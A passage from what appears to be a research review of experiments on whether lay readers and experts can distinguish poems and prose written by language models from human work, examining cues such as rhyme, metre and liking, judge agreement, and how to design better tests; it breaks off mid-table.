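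This effect is much weaker than in the tests of older programs. By the formula, these readers went by rhyme in about 5% of their judgements, compared with 70% in Jhamtani and colleagues' experiment. These readers also agreed too little to have relied heavily on rhyme, because readers who went by it 70% of the time would have had a kappa of about 0.47. The 70% is probably an overestimate, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

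Differences between the tests could have weakened rhyme as a cue. Jhamtani and colleagues' readers had to pick out the human poem, and a missing rhyme stands out beside a poem that rhymes. Porter and Machery's readers knew which poet each set of poems was linked to, and anyone who knew that Walt Whitman mostly wrote free verse had reason to distrust a rhymed poem under his name. By 2024, many people had also seen ChatGPT write rhymed verse.

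Porter and Machery did not record metre, which ChatGPT used along with rhyme. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, classified the form of 49 of the machine poems and found that all but two alternated stressed and unstressed syllables, usually strictly. The human poems included free verse by Whitman and Allen Ginsberg. A poem in this collection that rhymed throughout would therefore usually have scanned as well, so some of the small effect credited to rhyme may be due to metre.

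### Liking and clarity

For a second experiment, Porter and Machery recruited 696 new readers and gave them ten of the poems, five by human poets and five by ChatGPT. Readers rated each poem from 1 to 7 on fourteen qualities, such as beauty, imagery, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that human poets had written all the poems and another that an AI had. They gave the third group, of 230 readers, no information about authorship and asked them to judge who wrote each poem after rating it.

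All five machine poems scored higher for overall quality than all five human ones. Their lead was largest in rhythm, at 1.17 points, and smallest in originality, at 0.06. This seems to suggest that lay readers noticed ChatGPT's regular metre and valued it.

But the ratings were so closely related that it is hard to treat any one of them as a judgement of that quality alone. The average correlation between pairs of qualities was 0.77, where 1 would mean that two ratings always rose and fell together. Readers who admired a poem's imagery generally admired its rhythm and wit too. They seem to have based all fourteen ratings on one overall impression, although the near-zero gap in originality shows that they drew some distinctions.

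Readers' overall impression of a poem predicted their verdicts far better than its form did. Among readers told nothing about authorship, a model based on authorship, length and rhyme explained 1.3% of the variation in answers, while one based on authorship and readers' ratings of the poems explained 14.8%. The strongest predictor combined the ratings for imagery, mood and theme, which Porter and Machery call "atmosphere". They report no comparable effect for a combination of rhythm, sound and lyricism. Once the model included the ratings, the machine's poems no longer had an advantage.

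The comparison is somewhat biased against rhyme. Whether a poem rhymes is the same for every reader, so rhyme could explain only differences between the ten poems, while ratings could also explain why two readers disagreed about the same poem. Rhyme may also have raised the ratings, in which case some of rhyme's effect will appear as an effect of liking in a model that includes ratings. Readers also said whether each poem rhymed well, badly or not at all, but Porter and Machery did not use those answers in their models of who readers thought wrote the poems.

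Porter and Machery think that readers preferred the machine's poems because they were easier to understand. Readers expected to like human poetry more, so they took their preference as a sign that a person had written the poem. In the first experiment, where readers could explain their verdicts, 144 explanations for human poems used some version of "doesn't make sense", compared with 29 for machine poems.

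Those 173 remarks are a small part of the 5,238 explanations readers wrote. Some of the confusion also had little to do with poetic depth. Davis points out that four of the five genuine Chaucer poems were in the original Middle English.

A reanalysis of the second experiment in *Beauty Is Human* measured more directly how liking a poem affected readers' guesses about who wrote it. It compared the same reader's judgments of different poems, adjusting for how human each poem seemed to readers in general. Each extra point a reader gave a poem for overall quality went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of a "human" answer. The rise was nearly the same for machine poems (11.7) and human ones (11.4), so liking a poem swayed readers towards "human" whether or not that was the right answer.

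Readers' taste mostly misled them about these ten poems. Readers told nothing about authorship rated the machine poems 5.30 on average for overall quality and the human poems 4.18. If the slope of 11.5 percentage points per rating point also holds between poems, that gap should have made readers call the machine poems human about 13 percentage points more often than the human poems. The actual difference was six points (61% against 55%). Something else seems to have helped readers judge correctly, but not enough to outweigh their taste. Porter and Machery's own model shows the same tendency after adjusting for the ratings, but the effect is not statistically significant.

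Readers' explanations for their verdicts fit this account. *Beauty Is Human* searched the 5,238 explanations for terms of merit, such as "beautiful", "emotion" and "soul", and found them in 8.5%. Of those explanations, 90% accompanied a "human" verdict. Terms for a lack of merit, such as "generic" or "cliché", appeared in 4.4%, and only 7% of those explanations accompanied a "human" verdict. The search included no words for rhyme or metre, so it doesn't show how often readers mentioned either.

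### Davis's objection

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the title of Porter and Machery's article misleading and argued that the human and machine poems in their study are easy to tell apart. He proposed attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly classifies about 88% of the machine poems and 88% of the human ones. When Davis applied it to the 702 poems in an anthology of verse in English, it was right 85% of the time.

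The rule works because ChatGPT's range was narrow. Of the 49 poems Davis analysed, 42 consisted of four-line stanzas, and nearly all of those rhymed AABB or ABAB. Apart from the Shakespeare imitations, which were all sonnets, the poems did not resemble the styles they were meant to copy. Davis also found the poems banal, with no original thought or phrase except possibly among the Chaucer imitations.

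Davis left out another machine poem because ChatGPT had copied lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. An imitation of Emily Dickinson also began with a complete stanza of her "Hope is the thing with feathers", and one of Byron began with his most famous line. Readers had some reason to call these poems human, but three poems out of fifty are too few to explain the overall result.

The rule shows that the poems contained a highly valid cue, but not that readers should have known about it. Davis devised it knowing which poems were machine-written, while the readers never learned whether they were right. The rule's accuracy also depends on which human poets were chosen. Davis suggests that readers might have liked the human poems better if they had included work by poets such as Longfellow, Tennyson, Housman and Kipling. Those poets often wrote in rhymed stanzas, so including them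 would have made the rule less accurate.

The word "indistinguishable" in Porter and Machery's title refers to what readers could do, and their readers did fail to tell the machine's poems from human ones. Davis objects that the word sounds like a property of the poems. Both could accept the statement that untrained readers did not distinguish poems that differed plainly in form. Davis thinks Porter and Machery are clearly right about why readers liked the machine's poems.

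Davis also predicts that readers would score very highly if they first saw five labelled poems of each kind, but he did not test this. Porter and Machery, whom he thanks for "helpful information and encouraging feedback", do not appear to have published a reply.

### Czech verse with and without a gap in rhyme

In Porter and Machery's collection, rhyme varied along with the poet, the period and the difficulty of the language. The Czech experiment in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* matched its poems more closely. The researchers cut sixteen published poems at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza, and compared the result with the poet's own. Each of 126 native speakers judged sixteen stanzas, and none saw both versions of the same stanza.

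Some of the poems were nonsense verse by three twentieth-century authors, which usually rhymes. The others were contemporary poems from an online magazine, mostly in free verse. GPT-4.5 often added rhyme to the free verse. For example, Marie Iljašenko's "The Jellyfish Museum" describes two old acquaintances meeting among tanks of glowing jellyfish. It doesn't rhyme, but GPT-4.5 continued it in the simple rhymes of a conventional love poem.

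After guessing who wrote a stanza, readers rated it on several scales. The table gives the average ratings, where a higher number means more of the quality. The last two columns show how much higher the machine's stanzas scored than the human ones.

| Quality | Modern: AI | Modern: human | Nonsense: AI | Nonsense: human | AI lead, modern | AI lead, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | 1.08 | 0.31 | 1.54 | 1.53 | +0.77 | +0.01 |
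| Making sense | 2.49 | 1.61 | 1.80 | 1.71 | +0.88 | +0.09 |
| Seriousness | 2.50 | 1.63 | 1.19 | 1.01 | +0.87 | +0.18 |
| Imagination | 2.30 | 1.78 | 2.10 | 2.25 | +0.52 | −0.15 |
| Playfulness | 1.86 | 1.64 | 2.40 | 2.56 | +0.22 | −0.16 |

Readers were right 51.4% of the time on the nonsense verse, where human and machine stanzas rhymed equally well. That is about the same as guessing. They were right only 40.2% of the time on the modern verse, where the machine rhymed more. We would expect this pattern if readers took rhyme as a sign of a human author.

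The other rows of the table fit the results just as well. In modern verse, readers also found the machine's stanzas more sensible, more serious and more imaginative than the human ones, but in nonsense verse those differences nearly vanished or reversed. Readers who judged by sense and ignored rhyme could have produced the same two accuracies. The experiment also used only sixteen machine stanzas and sixteen human ones, divided between the genres, so a few unusual poems could have influenced the comparison.

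In the researchers' regression, rhyme ratings had no significant effect on whether readers judged correctly (p = 0.744). Rhyme could still have affected how often they answered "human", because a cue can strongly affect verdicts without changing the overall rate of correct answers.

Suppose readers call 60% of rhymed stanzas and 40% of unrhymed ones human, regardless of who wrote them. They will be right about 60% of the rhymed human stanzas but only 40% of the rhymed machine ones. The figures are reversed for unrhymed stanzas. With equal numbers of human and machine stanzas in each group, accuracy is 50% for both rhymed and unrhymed stanzas, so rhyme doesn't affect accuracy even though it shifts verdicts by 20 percentage points.

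The researchers compared several of the ratings between stanzas that readers believed were human and those they believed were machine-made, which is a better way to look for the cues readers use.

| Rating | Believed human | Believed AI | Actually human | Actually AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Making sense | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Imagination | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

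Readers liked the stanzas they attributed to people much more than those they attributed to AI, although they actually preferred the machine's stanzas. The same reversal occurred for sense and imagination. Liking was tied to their verdicts even more clearly than in Porter and Machery's experiment, and was again a misleading guide to authorship. The article reports the comparison for rhyme only in its supplementary material.

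### Poems without rhyme

Japanese haiku don't rhyme, so researchers can use them to study these impressions without the influence of rhyme. A regular haiku has three lines of five, seven and five morae, units of timing close to syllables, and traditionally includes a word associated with a season.

In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) had six language models write haiku and kept only those with the correct pattern and a seasonal word. One by GPT-5 reads, in translation, "In the evening summer shower, the children's laughter has vanished." The researchers mixed the machine haiku with twelve prize-winning human ones. Each of 144 students at Japanese universities then judged six haiku by one model and six by people.

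| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 50.3% |
| StableLM-7B | 52.4% |
| LLM-JP | 59.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 61.1% |
| LLaMA-2 | 67.0% |

The students could not tell haiku by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5, the two large commercial models, from prize-winning human work. They took 53% of GPT-5's haiku for human, and 52% of the human haiku they saw alongside them (percentages calculated from the published counts). Each figure is based on 288 judgements and has a margin of error of about six points. The students did better against most of the small models, so the task was not impossible. Their accuracy varied widely from one haiku to the next.

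The students also rated each haiku on seven qualities, including fluency, coherence and how much they liked it, and on how well it fitted its theme. Oddi and colleagues tested how well a model could predict the students' verdicts from these ratings. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen haiku judged human than to a randomly chosen one judged machine-made. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

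Students' ratings of a haiku predicted whether they thought a human had written it, with an AUC of 0.793. Liking was the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 1.72, enough to raise an even chance of a "human" verdict to 63%. Haiku-like wording followed at 1.36. The same ratings predicted whether the verdict was correct with an AUC of only 0.505, where 0.5 is chance.

The second AUC has the same weakness as the Czech regression, because it concerns whether students' verdicts were correct, not who wrote the haiku. If students had liked the human haiku more and judged by liking, they would often have been right about both the haiku they liked and those they disliked. Liking would then have been a valid cue to authorship without predicting which verdicts were correct. The average ratings are stronger evidence that students' impressions could do little to separate human from machine haiku,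 because the ratings were largely similar for both.

The students who judged the haiku therefore relied on cues that did little to distinguish machine-written poems from human ones. Neither rhyme nor the number of morae could have guided them, so readers can be misled even without a conspicuous formal feature. Like Porter and Machery's readers, these students seem to have expected a machine to write less well than a person.

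In a Hebrew experiment, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (*Creating a digital poet*, 2026) coached GPT-4 for seven months as in a poetry workshop, criticising its drafts and asking for revisions. It learned to write coherent free verse in the style of contemporary poets, but they could not teach it to maintain classical rhyme and metre. Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged three of its poems and three by established poets. They judged the poets' work to be human 54% of the time and GPT-4's work to be human 52% of the time.

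Readers in the Hebrew test were right 51% of the time, compared with 40.2% for modern Czech verse, where the machine had added rhyme. The added rhyme may have attracted readers to the machine's poems, but the comparison is weak evidence for this because the Hebrew test had only 300 judgements, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 57%, and the two experiments differ in many other ways. For example, the machine's Hebrew poems had benefited from expert coaching and from selection by the team.

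Other recent studies measure accuracy without isolating what readers relied on. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four people with more than ten years of schooling in classical Chinese literature each judged 600 poems. Their macro-F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for human and machine poems, averaged 39.28%. Random guessing would give about 50% if the two kinds were equally common. A misleading cue could produce such a low score, but so could giving the same answer to nearly every poem. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts on verse by newer open models, but from only sixteen people.

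### Does liking come before the verdict?

All three studies that asked for ratings found that readers attributed the poems they liked to people. Porter and Machery propose that readers like a poem first, then treat their liking as evidence that a person wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* sets out three alternatives. Readers may decide that a person wrote a poem and enjoy it more for that reason. A separate impression, such as a sense that the author meant something, may raise both their liking and their belief that a person wrote it. Or readers may want their rating and their judgment of authorship to agree.

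Readers' beliefs about who wrote a poem can affect how much they like it. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, readers told that the poems were by human poets rated them 0.81 points higher than readers told they were by an AI. Among readers told nothing about authorship, a poem that a reader judged human scored 0.89 points higher than one the same reader judged machine-made, after allowing for differences between the poems. The two gaps are so similar that belief alone could in principle explain why readers gave higher ratings to poems they judged human.

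The order of the questions does not show whether liking a poem affects beliefs about its authorship or the reverse. Porter and Machery asked for ratings first, and the Czech researchers asked about authorship first, but liking and belief were related in both studies. *Beauty Is Human* also describes an experiment on computer-generated images that randomised the order and found that it made no difference. Readers can form a belief before anyone asks about it, and the consent page for Porter and Machery's second experiment had already told participants that the study concerned authorship.

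People also tend to judge pictures they like to be human-made. *Beauty Is Human* analysed an online test in which people judged whether each of fifty pictures was human-made or AI-generated, then named a favourite. The 9,152 respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between pictures and between people. The difference was positive for all fifty pictures. It was about as large among people who said they had looked for small errors, such as badly drawn hands (23.4 points), as among those who said they had judged good or creative art to be human (23.8 points). Liking a picture may therefore sway people even when they believe they are checking for something else.

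If liking a poem leads readers to believe a person wrote it, as attribute substitution implies, rhyme and metre could sway their verdicts simply by making the verse more pleasant. But if readers like a poem more because they already believe a person wrote it, we can learn little from their ratings about why they believed that. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change how much readers enjoy a poem without changing the poem, and none of these studies did so.

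## How far lay judgements of machine text can be trusted

Readers of chatbot verse tend to assume that a person wrote the poems they like, and they are often wrong. This makes them unreliable at identifying machine-written poems, though they may still be good judges of poetry.

Lay judges can be reliable by agreeing with each other, by agreeing with experts, or by correctly identifying whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Judges who share a mistaken belief will agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers need separate evidence for each kind of reliability. Much of that evidence comes from stories and news articles, and the rest from verse.

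### Do lay judges agree with each other?

Two judges will often give the same answer by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, as with Fleiss' kappa. If two people each call 65% of texts human, choosing at random, they will agree on about 54% of the texts, but alpha will be 0.

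In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by people or by machines. The machine-written texts came from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 or its more capable successor, GPT-3. Each worker read five texts of a little over a hundred words each. Workers in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" about 65% of the time. Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was between 0.00 and 0.05 for all three kinds of text, so one worker's verdict was almost no help in predicting another's.

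Workers also disagree about quality. For *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had three workers rate each of 200 short human-written stories from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to a prompt. They ran the task on three days, each time with new workers who met the same entry requirements. Alpha for grammar was 0.21 on the first day, −0.03 on the second and 0.18 on the third. The negative value means that workers agreed slightly less than they would by chance.

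Three English teachers who rated the same stories agreed with each other hardly more than the first day's crowd workers did, which suggests that carelessness alone does not explain the workers' disagreement.

| Alpha on human stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, first day | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Teachers | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

All three teachers gave the same grammar rating to 35.5% of the stories, while all three workers did so for only 15.5%. However, the teachers' grammar ratings averaged 4.50 out of 5, and judges who give mostly high marks will often match by chance. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so these matches raise it only a little.

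Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 stories they had disagreed on most. They rated the stories again before talking, and in about 20% of cases one of them disagreed with their own earlier rating. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories. Some disputes arose because one teacher lacked background knowledge, and others because the two applied different rules, for example on whether slang that suits a story counts as bad grammar. Their low agreement therefore came partly from lapses and unstated standards, which a clearer task could reduce.

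Raw agreement can also be high among judges who don't distinguish human from machine text. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, had several language models rate stories by humans and by GPT-2, three times each. An early model, text-curie-001, gave the same cohesiveness rating all three times for about half of the stories, and its average was 2.82 for both groups. Three teachers gave identical ratings to only 27% of the human stories and 17% of GPT-2's, but they rated the human stories higher on average, at 4.29 against 3.19.

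Individual quirks like the teachers' largely cancel out over hundreds of ratings, so a panel that disagrees about single texts can still show which group of texts is better. Adding more judges does not remove a bias they all share.

Lay readers of verse disagree too. *PoeLM* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that writes Spanish and Basque verse to a given metre and rhyme scheme. Volunteers chose the best of six Spanish poems the program had written from the same first line. Other volunteers then ranked the chosen poem against the one the program had ranked highest. When the two differed, the second group preferred the volunteer's choice 59% of the time. With so few comparisons, that is barely distinguishable from an even split.

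### Do they agree with experts?

Karpinska and colleagues also had workers and teachers rate 200 stories that GPT-2 had written from the same prompts. The stories were generally grammatical but often strayed from the prompt. The table shows how much higher each group rated the human stories than GPT-2's. The first row uses the average of the three days' ratings for human stories.

| Judges | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
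|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw only one kind of story | +0.01 | +0.21 | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| Workers who saw both kinds side by side | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.79 | +0.49 |
| Karpinska and colleagues' teachers | −0.06 | +0.65 | +1.28 | +0.73 |
| Chiang and Lee's teachers | +0.20 | +1.10 | +0.97 | +1.19 |

Workers who saw only one kind of story gave GPT-2's stories almost the same marks as human stories. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories on everything but grammar, although they did not know that a machine had written the others. Karpinska and colleagues repeated the test with three more teachers, hired through the freelance website Upwork, who also preferred the human stories. Chiang and Lee also hired three teachers through Upwork, which brings the total to nine teachers in three panels.

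Much of the difference between workers and teachers came from how the task was set up. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, their preference for the human one was about two-thirds as strong as the teachers' on coherence, relevance and likability. Workers seem to have been able to notice GPT-2's faults but had no standard to judge them against. The teachers said they needed ten to twenty stories to settle on a standard, and most workers rated only one or two. The same three teachers also rated both sets, a week apart, while different workers rated each set. The comparison therefore favoured the teachers, apart from any advantage their training gave them.

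A pair test of verse helps lay judges more than showing them one poem at a time, because they can always compare the machine poem with a human one. Lau and colleagues' crowd workers had this advantage, but still did little better than chance at telling poems by Deep-speare's full system from human ones, despite the machine poems' poor readability.

Some qualities of a text may not need expert judges. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes research in which crowd workers struggled to assess whether a text was useful or repetitive but judged other qualities adequately. In the ratings Karpinska and colleagues collected, for instance, workers and teachers agreed that the human and GPT-2 stories were about equally grammatical.

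Lay readers may also disagree with experts because their tastes differ. Ormazabal and colleagues took the first lines of fifty Spanish poems by renowned poets and compared three continuations of each: the poet's own, one a volunteer wrote in about five minutes, and one by the program. Three non-expert volunteers, all university-educated native speakers who knew the basics of formal verse, ranked each set.

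| Comparison | Share of rankings |
|---|---|
| Poet above volunteer | 54.0% |
| Poet above program | 62.7% |
| Volunteer above program | 60.7% |

The rankers put the five-minute poem above the renowned poet's in 46% of the 150 rankings. The margin of error is about eight points, so the test shows no clear preference for the renowned poets. The same readers clearly preferred both kinds of human poem to the program's, so they were not ranking at random. Ormazabal and colleagues suggest that these readers favoured plainer language, much as Porter and Machery thought readers of ChatGPT's poems favoured poems they could understand.

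The design may have helped the amateurs. Some volunteers both wrote poems and ranked other people's, so the writers and rankers probably had similar tastes. The poets' lines were also decades old. The result is good evidence that these readers did not share the judgement that made the poets renowned, but weaker evidence of why.

### Are they right about the source?

Workers in Clark and colleagues' study correctly distinguished human from machine text 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3. Accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%. Workers did not become less confident as the task got harder, choosing "definitely human" or "definitely machine" about half the time with both models.

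Clark and colleagues also asked workers to explain their answers, and classified 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 groups. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, 25% concerned content, and 28% were beliefs about what machines can do. One worker wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer and messes up". Another thought a machine would not understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that story.

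Like the judges of Deep-speare, Clark and colleagues' workers relied on features they could check quickly. Deep-speare's judges shared a cue, rhyme, but the workers drew opposite conclusions from the same features. Some cited spelling mistakes as proof of a human author and others as proof of a machine, which helps to explain why the workers' agreement with one another was close to zero.

More recent lay judges have been just as confident and no more accurate. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave sixty articles to four people who rarely used chatbots or did not use them for writing. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote the other half under the same headlines. The four called about 57% of the machine articles machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, which gives a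 d′ of about 0.13. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5.

Their explanations show several mistaken beliefs about machine writing. They treated any unusual or "fancy" word as a sign of AI, and often attributed neutral prose to AI as well. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the human articles contained more errors.

The gap between lay readers and specialists has sometimes been just as wide with verse. In Wang and colleagues' pair test of Chinese quatrains, ordinary readers did little better than guessing, while the four specialists were right 93% of the time when they gave an answer. Four people are a small sample, but luck alone could not plausibly explain a score that high.

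Newer tests of verse mostly have too few readers to detect small differences. The Hebrew test by Tohar and colleagues had only 300 judgements, and the English test by Biswas and colleagues, which gave each reader twenty poems, had at most 320. Even if those judgements were independent, the margin of error on overall accuracy in each test would be more than five percentage points.

Adding judges makes an estimate more precise, but it does not necessarily make the verdicts more accurate, because a majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the judges have, including a tendency to be wrong. Suppose five people judge a poem independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 68% of the time. If each has a 46.6% chance, the average in Porter and Machery's first experiment, the majority will be right 43.6% of the time.

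### Training and screening

Clark and colleagues tried three ways of training new workers to recognise GPT-3's writing. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. The second judged three practice texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. The third practised on the same texts, each paired with a human or machine text written from the same prompt. In all, 1,170 people took part.

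| Training | Accuracy | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% |
| Practice texts | 55% | 65% |
| Practice pairs | 53% | 53% |

Only the practice texts raised accuracy significantly, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. They had a larger effect on what workers looked for. The share of reasons that concerned content doubled from 25% to 50%, and the share that concerned form fell from 47% to 33%. Workers' confidence rose by about 15 points, but their accuracy rose by only five.

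Davis predicted that readers would easily recognise ChatGPT's poems after seeing five labelled examples of each kind. Clark and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt this but does not refute it. A reader could learn to spot ChatGPT's rhymed four-line stanzas from a few examples, while GPT-3's stories and recipes had no such conspicuous feature.

Screening workers also has limited effects. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiments, restricting the task to experienced workers in English-speaking countries with good records seemed at first to improve agreement, raising alpha for grammar from 0.08 to 0.21. But on the second day, workers who had passed the same screening produced an alpha of −0.03. Employers on the site rarely reject work, so nearly everyone has a good record.

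More seriously, many workers barely read the stories. Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions, because the site's own timer keeps running when a worker opens several tasks at once. One worker averaged six minutes per story by the site's timer, but the true average was 22 seconds. Excluding workers who typically took less than 40 seconds eliminated about 42% of the ratings.

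In Clark and colleagues' test, untrained workers could not recognise GPT-3's writing even after the researchers screened out rushed workers. The researchers rejected 445 people, almost a fifth of those who took part in either experiment, for giving copied, vague or irrelevant explanations of their answers.

Expert ratings do not have to cost much more than crowd ratings. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 for crowd workers to rate 200 stories and $187.50 for teachers to rate the same number.

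### Knowing poetry and knowing machine text

An expert in this field could be someone who knows poetry or someone who knows how machines write. Wang and colleagues used experts in Chinese literature. In 2016 that expertise was enough, because the program's poems had faults that a trained reader of classical verse could recognise without having seen machine verse.

Knowledge of poetry seems to help readers less when they judge verse by newer models. In Porter and Machery's study and in the Czech one, experience with poetry did not measurably improve accuracy. The four readers in *Who Wrote This Line?* had long schooling in classical Chinese literature, but they also did badly when judging new poems in classical forms, some by living authors and others by four recent language models.

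Those poems did contain evidence of their source. A small language model trained on labelled examples from the collection separated human from machine poems with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Even a simple statistic, based on how predictable each character is to a language model, reached 0.86. The four readers had no labelled examples to learn from, so they may have been able to use the right cues but not known which ones to look for.

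In the same study, the four models that had written the machine poems were also asked to identify poems' sources. On average they recognised only 19% of the machine poems. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, recognised 16% of its own. Evidently, a model that can write in a classical form can't necessarily recognise machine-written poems in that form.

People familiar with machine text have judged it much more accurately, at least with prose. Besides four inexperienced judges, Russell and colleagues recruited five people who often used chatbots for writing or editing. These five judged 300 articles, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1-pro or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Individually they were right about 91% of the time on average, but their majority vote was wrong about only one article. We would expect a result close to this if the judges made their mistakes independently,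 because a majority would then be right about 99% of the time.

They noticed different things. One looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as *testament* and *crucial*, and another looked for quotations that sounded unnatural. Only one noticed that the machines kept using the same names, although *Emily* or *Sarah* appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

The paper's title suggests that frequent users in general are good at this, but the five had passed a demanding selection. One had scored almost perfectly in a pilot study. The team then recruited ten more people with similar experience and tested them on five difficult articles. Five passed, and four of those then got at least 90% of the first sixty articles right, so six of the ten did not qualify. One of the inexperienced judges also used chatbots every day, but not for writing. The five selected judges then judged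 240 new articles, and their majority vote missed only one, so the selection cannot explain the later results.

One of the five experts did much worse after starting to rely on the wrong cue. This judge identified every article correctly in the batch that included Claude's work. When the machine articles came from o1-pro, which used more contractions and slang, the judge took the informality as a sign of a human author and recognised only 17% of them. For the final batch, Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro a list of the experts' clues and told it to avoid them. The judge recognised none of its articles, and was right about only 48% of the batch overall. The majority vote was still right about all sixty articles, because the other four experts were using different clues.

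It is uncertain how well this expertise would transfer to poems. The articles averaged roughly 700 words, which leaves room for a characteristic word or sentence pattern to recur, while a quatrain may have only thirty words. Length affects how well automatic detectors perform. In *Who Wrote This Line?*, one statistic scored 0.86 on single poems, which averaged about 59 characters, and 0.99 on groups of six. The clues also go out of date quickly. An editor who learned to recognise the words characteristic of GPT-4o in 2024 would need to learn new ones for later models.

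### When ordinary readers are the right judges

All of this counts against using lay judges to establish who wrote a text, or whether a poem meets a standard that takes training to apply. Asking them what they enjoy is still reasonable. If a publisher wants to know whether ordinary readers will like a book of verse, those readers' responses measure this directly, while an expert can at best predict them.

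The teachers' ratings support this. Their alphas for likability ranged from −0.21 to 0.08 across the two studies, so they had no shared standard of enjoyment for correcting anyone else's. Ormazabal and colleagues' readers were not wrong about their own taste when they preferred an amateur's poem to a renowned poet's. Readers who knew the poets' reputations might have ranked the renowned poets higher, and their rankings might have shown less about how much they enjoyed the poems.

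Even asking readers which poems they enjoy takes care. The judges have to read the poems, which many paid workers may not do, and they should resemble the intended audience. They should also not know who wrote each poem, since Porter and Machery's readers gave higher ratings to poems they believed were by people. A preference formed in a minute may not last, because a plain poem can please at once but offer little more on a second reading, and a difficult one may take several readings to enjoy. Ormazabal and colleagues' rankings record only immediate preferences, so they cannot show which poems readers would have wanted to reread.

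## How to test whether judges rely on one feature

A reader's judgement of who wrote a poem, or of how enjoyable it is, does not show which features of the poem led to that judgement. Lau and colleagues' test of metre lacked a manipulation check and a version with metre but no rhyme. An experimenter can include both, and can check the result with other methods that have different weaknesses.

### Changing rhyme and metre in the same poems

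The most direct method is to write four versions of each machine quatrain, one with rhyme and metre, one with only rhyme, one with only metre, and one with neither. Obermeier and colleagues' word substitutions are a good model for these rewrites. Judges see the quatrains one at a time, mixed with human poems, and say whether a person wrote each one. Every judge sees all four kinds of quatrain but only one version of any one quatrain, because someone who saw two versions would notice the change.

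The experimenter then compares the share of "human" answers for the four versions. The results might look like these invented figures:

| | Without rhyme | With rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| **Without metre** | 40% | 54% |
| **With metre** | 46% | 56% |

On average, rhyme adds 12 points and metre adds 4. But metre adds 6 points to quatrains that don't rhyme and only 2 to those that do. An experimenter who removed metre only from rhymed quatrains, as Lau and colleagues did, would find only the 2-point effect and might conclude that readers hardly notice metre.

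A study must be large to show that metre matters more without rhyme. With 500 answers per version, the 95% margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points for the average effect of metre, but 8.8 for the difference between its effects with and without rhyme. Halving either margin would take four times as many answers.

This method fails if the rewriting changes more than the feature being tested. Adding a syllable to disrupt the metre also lengthens the line, so it is safer to keep the syllable count and the last word the same. "Rough winds do shake the darling buds of May" could become "Rough winds shake the darling buds in late May", which still has ten syllables. A reader who tried to keep the alternating beat would now stress *the*, *in* and the second syllable of *darling*.

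A manipulation check should confirm that the versions differ in metre and rhyme but not in sense or grammar. The people who do this check should not also judge authorship, because questions about metre would draw their attention to metre.

Ratings on a five-point scale may not be sensitive enough for such a check. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, had annotators rate stories written by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes. They expected five differences, mostly because larger models write better. The average ratings showed only two of the five, although the study was large enough that missing a real difference by chance was very unlikely. All five appeared when annotators instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one source to another. For metre, an experimenter could show checkers two versions of a line and ask which has the more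 regular beat.

### Pairs in which rhyme points the wrong way

An experimenter can test for reliance on rhyme by including conflict pairs in a pair test. In a conflict pair, the machine poem rhymes and the human poem doesn't, so a judge who takes rhyme as the sign of a human author will choose wrongly. A judge who goes by rhyme half the time and otherwise guesses will get a quarter of these pairs right on average.

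| Human poem | Machine poem | Accuracy |
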